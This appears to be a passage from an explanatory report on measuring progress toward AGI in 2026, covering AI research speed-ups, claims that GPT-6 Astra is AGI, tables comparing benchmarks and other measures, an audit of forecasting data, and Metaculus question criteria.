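They are less informative about how fast research is going, because agents can speed up work that they cannot finish alone. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time, the researcher spends the half-hour every time and does the whole task by hand in the other 54% of cases. That averages 2.1 hours, which is about 1.4 times as fast as working without the agent. The gain shrinks if failures are hard to spot, and TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a long time to correct.

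### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic tracks automation more directly, by estimating how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" while people supervise. In September 2026 it reported that this share had grown from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings. A model may misjudge how much an earlier model contributed, and nobody outside the company can repeat the ratings with the original records.

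Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research in mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. These dates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. If the share keeps gaining 25 points every six months, it reaches 51% in February 2027, whereas an S-shaped curve through the same two values passes 90% by then.

The share of work that AI leads can also rise without research going any faster. Suppose people on a team lead 100 pieces of work, and Claude then takes on 35 minor ones that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude now leads 26% of the total, but the original 100 take as long as before. The speed of progress is therefore more informative for forecasters than the share of work, although it is harder to attribute to AI.

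### Research speed as a proxy

To get a date for AGI from a measured speed-up, a forecaster also needs an estimate of how long AGI would take at the old pace, which METR's study does not address. If that estimate is ten years, a pace that stays twice as fast reduces it to five. At the ends of METR's range, a pace of 1.3 times gives nearly eight years and a pace of 3 times gives a little over three. It is also unclear whether research speed changes predictably enough to meet Muehlhauser's condition (a). The faster period at Anthropic is only a year long, and estimates of the speed-up went from at least 1.5 to 1.9 within about six weeks.

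Research speed also depends on more than AI's ability. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), but the company links this to both wider use of agents and more computing power. Companies can also slow down on purpose, as OpenAI did when it paused some training, and research would then slow even though the models were as capable as before.

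As with software releases, the parts of the work that AI cannot speed up limit the total gain, and they take up a growing share of the time as the rest gets faster. METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more information.

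Outsiders can't verify most of the data, and companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate the speed-up. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's study came out, and investors may like to hear that its research is accelerating. But a twofold speed-up would commit Anthropic to costly security work, which gives it a reason to report a slightly lower figure. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to publish such indicators. That would make more data available, but it could also give companies a stronger reason to influence the figures.

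Research speed does not meet condition (b) either, because no particular speed-up implies AGI. AI research consists largely of programming and experiments with measurable results, which suit current models. A system could do all of it and still be bad at negotiating with people or learning a trade. It might then build a system without those weaknesses, so forecasters have good reason to watch research speed as an early warning. But an AI as capable as an ordinary adult would count as AGI under some definitions without speeding up AI research, since most adults cannot do that research.

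## Where the measures agree and disagree about GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, two of the AI industry's best-known executives said that AGI had arrived, and both cited OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Most of the measures have results for Astra or a model close to it, so it is convenient for comparing the measures.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

At a press briefing for Astra's release on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap". He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide for themselves (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes him as saying "I think we're there".

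Brockman was vaguer elsewhere. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. When a reporter at the briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a news report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company's launch materials make no formal claim of AGI. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* reports that days earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very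 poorly defined term" at best.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra and promised 400,000 more Nvidia chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). OpenAI had trained the model on 100,000 Nvidia chips, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, so Huang was also advertising his product. TechSpot points out that he had already declared AGI once that year, before Astra arrived, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

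Neither man named a test or a definition. OpenAI has at least two definitions of AGI: the economic one in its charter and, according to Constantin, systems that are generally smarter than humans.

### Who disagreed

Gary Marcus, who had also criticised METR's time horizons, objected that Huang had offered no evidence and no definition. He says in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that Astra meets only one or two of the ten criteria he drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The two had agreed that meeting eight would be strong evidence of generality. The criteria include following the plot of an unfamiliar film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing a Pulitzer-worthy book and making a Nobel-worthy discovery.

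Forrester, a consultancy, argues in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that several of the ten tasks describe superintelligence. This is fair, because hardly anyone could do eight of the ten, and most definitions of AGI require only the abilities of a capable adult. Forrester also points out that Marcus helped write *A Definition of AGI*, which sets a lower standard. Marcus has an interest in the outcome, because the ten tasks are the terms of a bet that he wins if AI falls short.

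Two academics raised a different objection in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Toby Walsh said ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar games, covers only one part of general intelligence and there will probably never be a single test for all of it. Rebecca Johnson said she does not believe Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. The lack of a stable definition is an equally strong reason to doubt any confident claim that Astra is not AGI.

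### Astra and the older tests

On 10 September the AGI Society tried to supply the missing tests by publishing a comparison of Astra with tests that researchers have proposed. The society has a professional interest in the question, since its website promotes a conference and a journal on AGI. It would lose some of its purpose if everyone treated the term as marketing, and debate over whether AGI has arrived brings it attention.

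Its list starts with Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from how they built it. The coffee test requires a robot to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee, and the robot student test requires one to earn a degree. To pass Nils Nilsson's employment test, a machine must be able to do the jobs that people are paid to do. The list also covers intelligence tests, newer benchmarks, METR's time horizon, Google DeepMind's levels of AGI and the ten tasks from Marcus's bet.

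For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. In 2025, for example, researchers at the University of California, San Diego found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. Few people concluded that GPT-4.5 was AGI, so passing Turing's test, like winning at chess, no longer seems to be accepted as proof of general intelligence.

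Astra has direct results on ARC-AGI-3 and many other benchmarks. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates ordinary software, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests how well it automates a process with several steps. The society accepts these scores as evidence on several dimensions of general intelligence, but says that nobody has directly tested Astra on others. The coffee test requires a robot, and none of the Astra results the society cites involves one.

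The society also warns against crediting one model with another's work. In the same week, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped put it into a form that a computer can check. Even if the proof is correct, only Astra's help with that conversion counts as evidence about Astra.

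### The measures side by side

The table below covers the measures of AI from the earlier sections and lists paid-work tests separately from revenue. Brain-scan accuracy is left out because it does not apply to AI systems. "Missing" means Astra had no published figure by the end of September 2026.

| Measure | What it counts | Predictable? | Does any level imply AGI? | Main fault | Reading for Astra or the nearest model |
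| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | Fairly | None known | Ignores better algorithms | Missing; OpenAI gave only the number of chips |
| Individual benchmarks | Share of questions answered correctly | No | No | Saturate within a year or two | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4; 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Actions needed to finish unfamiliar games, compared with people | No | No, but a low score counts against AGI | Depends on the harness | 62.7% or 99.9% |
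| Epoch Capabilities Index | Results on many benchmarks, combined | Yes, over short periods | No | The unit means nothing by itself | 167 |
| Time horizon | Length of task completed half the time | Roughly | Disputed, from one month upwards | Too few long tasks | Missing; 11.3 to over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Share of human abilities | Points on a checklist | Unknown, with only two readings | 100%, by definition | Weights are a matter of opinion | Missing; 57% for GPT-5 |
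| Tests of paid work | Share of jobs done to an acceptable standard | Unknown, as the tests are new | Only if AI could do all remote work | Leave out teamwork and unwritten knowledge | 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam; 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index |
| Revenue | What customers pay | Grows, but unevenly | Only at an extreme level | Can fall as AI gets cheaper | None for a single model; $105 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic |
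| Speed of AI research | A company's pace compared with its earlier pace | Unknown, with one year of data | No | Outsiders cannot check the data | None for a single model; 1.9 times at Anthropic |

Agents' Last Exam, which the earlier sections did not cover, is a set of realistic office tasks.

OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's training run was its largest so far, but filling the gap in the first row requires the length of the run as well as the number of chips.

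### Same direction, different pace

Where Astra and an earlier model have comparable readings, Astra's is almost always higher, though not on Humanity's Last Exam. But the measures disagree about how large the step was, even between the same two models. These are scores for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 5.5% | 100% |
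| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| A second hacking test | 30% | 42% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.6% |

Taken alone, the first two rows support Brockman's view that Astra was a generational leap, but the last two suggest an ordinary upgrade. The ExploitBench score is suspect because Astra did far worse on newly discovered flaws, but the other three measures still differ widely.

Part of the difference comes from the uneven percentage scale. Comparing the odds of success corrects for this in the same way the Epoch index does. If the ARC-AGI-3 score is treated as a success rate, Astra's odds on that test were about 20 times Sol's, compared with only 1.4 times on OSWorld 2.0. Most of the gap remains after this correction, so Astra probably improved much more at unfamiliar games than at office software.

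OSWorld 2.0 also shows that a single score can miss part of an improvement. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol took about 75. A customer who pays for speed might value the time saved more than the seven extra points.

The index averages over such differences, and it puts Astra about six weeks ahead of the trend line that Epoch AI drew before the release, well within the margin of error. A model can therefore be a great advance on some tests even when its overall score is close to the forecast for its release date.

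### How much is left

The measures disagree more widely about how far Astra is from AGI. Astra has the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's adapter, and it missed only one problem on FrontierMath Tier 4. But it fails more than half of the tasks on AutomationBench. The best model on the Remote Labor Index in July failed more than four-fifths of the projects, and by Marcus's count Astra has yet to complete eight or nine of ten tasks.

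Each of these figures measures the distance to the top score on a test, and each test's designers chose a different standard for that score. The top score on FrontierMath requires solving problems whose answers its authors already know, and on the Remote Labor Index it requires producing work that a client would accept. The compute, index, revenue and research-speed measures have no top score, so they can't show how much distance remains unless someone chooses an endpoint.

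The definition in OpenAI's charter could in principle settle which top matters. As Business Standard explains, it requires a system to be good at most kinds of valuable work and able to do it without somebody directing each step. Astra has clearly advanced on the second requirement. Its score of 41.4% on AutomationBench is weak support for a claim that it outperforms people at *most* such work, although the benchmark was not designed to represent the whole economy. Epoch AI's trial on its own office tasks also gives that claim little support, since a later version of Astra fell short of the standard for an employee.

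### Shared faults and separate ones

Some of the faults in the table affect only one measure. Falling prices distort only revenue, and only one measure depends on how an examiner weighs memory against mathematics. A forecaster can partly correct for these faults by comparing several measures. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 but close to the trend on the Epoch index, and that difference was a reason to examine the harness.

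The index, METR's original time horizons and METR's estimate for Anthropic all lean toward tasks that are easy to grade. If AI improves faster at those tasks than at others, all three will overstate progress.

Averaging the measures does not remove an error they all share. Independent errors partly cancel, so the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measures. If nine measures each have an independent error of about 9 points, their average has an error of about 3 points. But if all nine also read 9 points too high for the same reason, their average is still 9 points too high, and adding more measures of the same kind would not change that.

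The measures' other shared fault is that they have no agreed end point. Even with the checklist of human abilities, people still disagree about what belongs on the list.

### An audit of the evidence

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a single-author preprint, examines how well the public records fit together. Costa set out to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones, found that the data could not support the analysis he wanted, and audited the data's problems instead.

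Costa collected 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events up to 12 August 2026, three weeks before Astra's release. The events included model releases, test results, corrections and discoveries of contamination. He then asked five questions. Does a forecast state its target clearly? Do enough systems have readings for both the predictor and the outcome? Have researchers worked out how scores on a new version of a benchmark relate to scores on the old one? Does the record include the testing conditions? And does the stated uncertainty allow for results that come from the same source?

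The second question caused the most trouble. A forecaster who wants to predict time horizons from training compute needs systems for which both are known. Costa's counts imply this breakdown:

| What the public record contains | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute and time horizon | 7 | 0 |
| Compute only | 1 | 35 |
| Time horizon only | 19 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 35 |

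Only seven of the 62 systems can be used, and most of them are of similar age. The missing data isn't random either, because none of the closed models from 2026 has a compute figure. (Closed models run only on their developers' terms, unlike open-weight models, which anyone can download.) Astra had neither reading at its release, so it would have needed its own row.

Costa's work on new versions of tests is relevant to the speed-up since 2024. He compared seven systems that METR had measured on both its original tasks and Time Horizon 1.1. A doubling on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase (1.206 doublings) on the new one. A forecaster who plotted early models' results from the old version together with later models' results from the new one could therefore mistake part of the effect of changing the test for faster progress. METR's own doubling time for models released since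 2024 shifted by a similar proportion when it changed the tasks.

With so few systems, the size of this effect is uncertain (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% change would take about 31 shared systems. He also compared MMLU with a harder successor, MMLU-Pro, on six systems. The relation was close to one-for-one on a logistic scale but nearly two-for-one on a logarithmic scale. So whether a new test stretches the old scale can depend on which formula the analyst picks.

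Finally, he found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) came from METR's programme, and only six appeared in peer-reviewed publications. The 52 results are not independent confirmations, because they share the programme's tasks and scoring.

The 73% probably exaggerates the problem. Costa recorded METR's horizons at both 50% and 80% success for 26 systems, giving 52 readings. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58%. He also chose his systems partly for an analysis that needed METR's data, and he says the sample is not a census. His point about independence still holds, but the percentage describes his collection, not the whole field.

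Costa wants forecasters to report the exact test version, harness and computing budget behind each number, and to check their methods against past data. He also suggests retesting the same group of open-weight models whenever a benchmark changes. Their training compute is usually known, so this would start to fill the empty cell in the top row of the table. He does not conclude that forecasting is impossible or propose another index.

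### When the end point is a form of words

Even with better data, forecasters would still have to define what they are predicting. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, has avoided arguments over the word AGI by writing detailed criteria. For "weakly general AI", a single system has to pass a Turing test of the kind used for the discontinued Loebner Prize and score 90% on a test of common sense. It must also do better than three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with less than 100 hours of play.

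Between August 2025 and July 2026, AI scores rose on nearly every measure, yet the median date on this question moved later, to August 2028. This is probably because of the question's specific requirements. The model must have been trained on fewer than ten SAT exams, which developers who train on much of the internet can hardly show, however much their models improve at research mathematics. The question also requires an old-fashioned Turing test and a game from 1984, and companies gain little from working on either.

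The date can also slip simply because time passes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to the coming year, 20% to the year after and 50% to later years or never. The median is two years away. If nobody announces a system that meets the criteria in the first year, the second year's 20% becomes 20 out of the remaining 70, or 29%. The median then moves well beyond the second year, even though the forecaster has learned nothing else.

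Metaculus has a second, stricter question about the first "general" AI system, which must also be able to direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car. In July 2026 its median was October 2032, four years later than the median for the weaker question, although forecasters on both questions could see the same benchmark scores.
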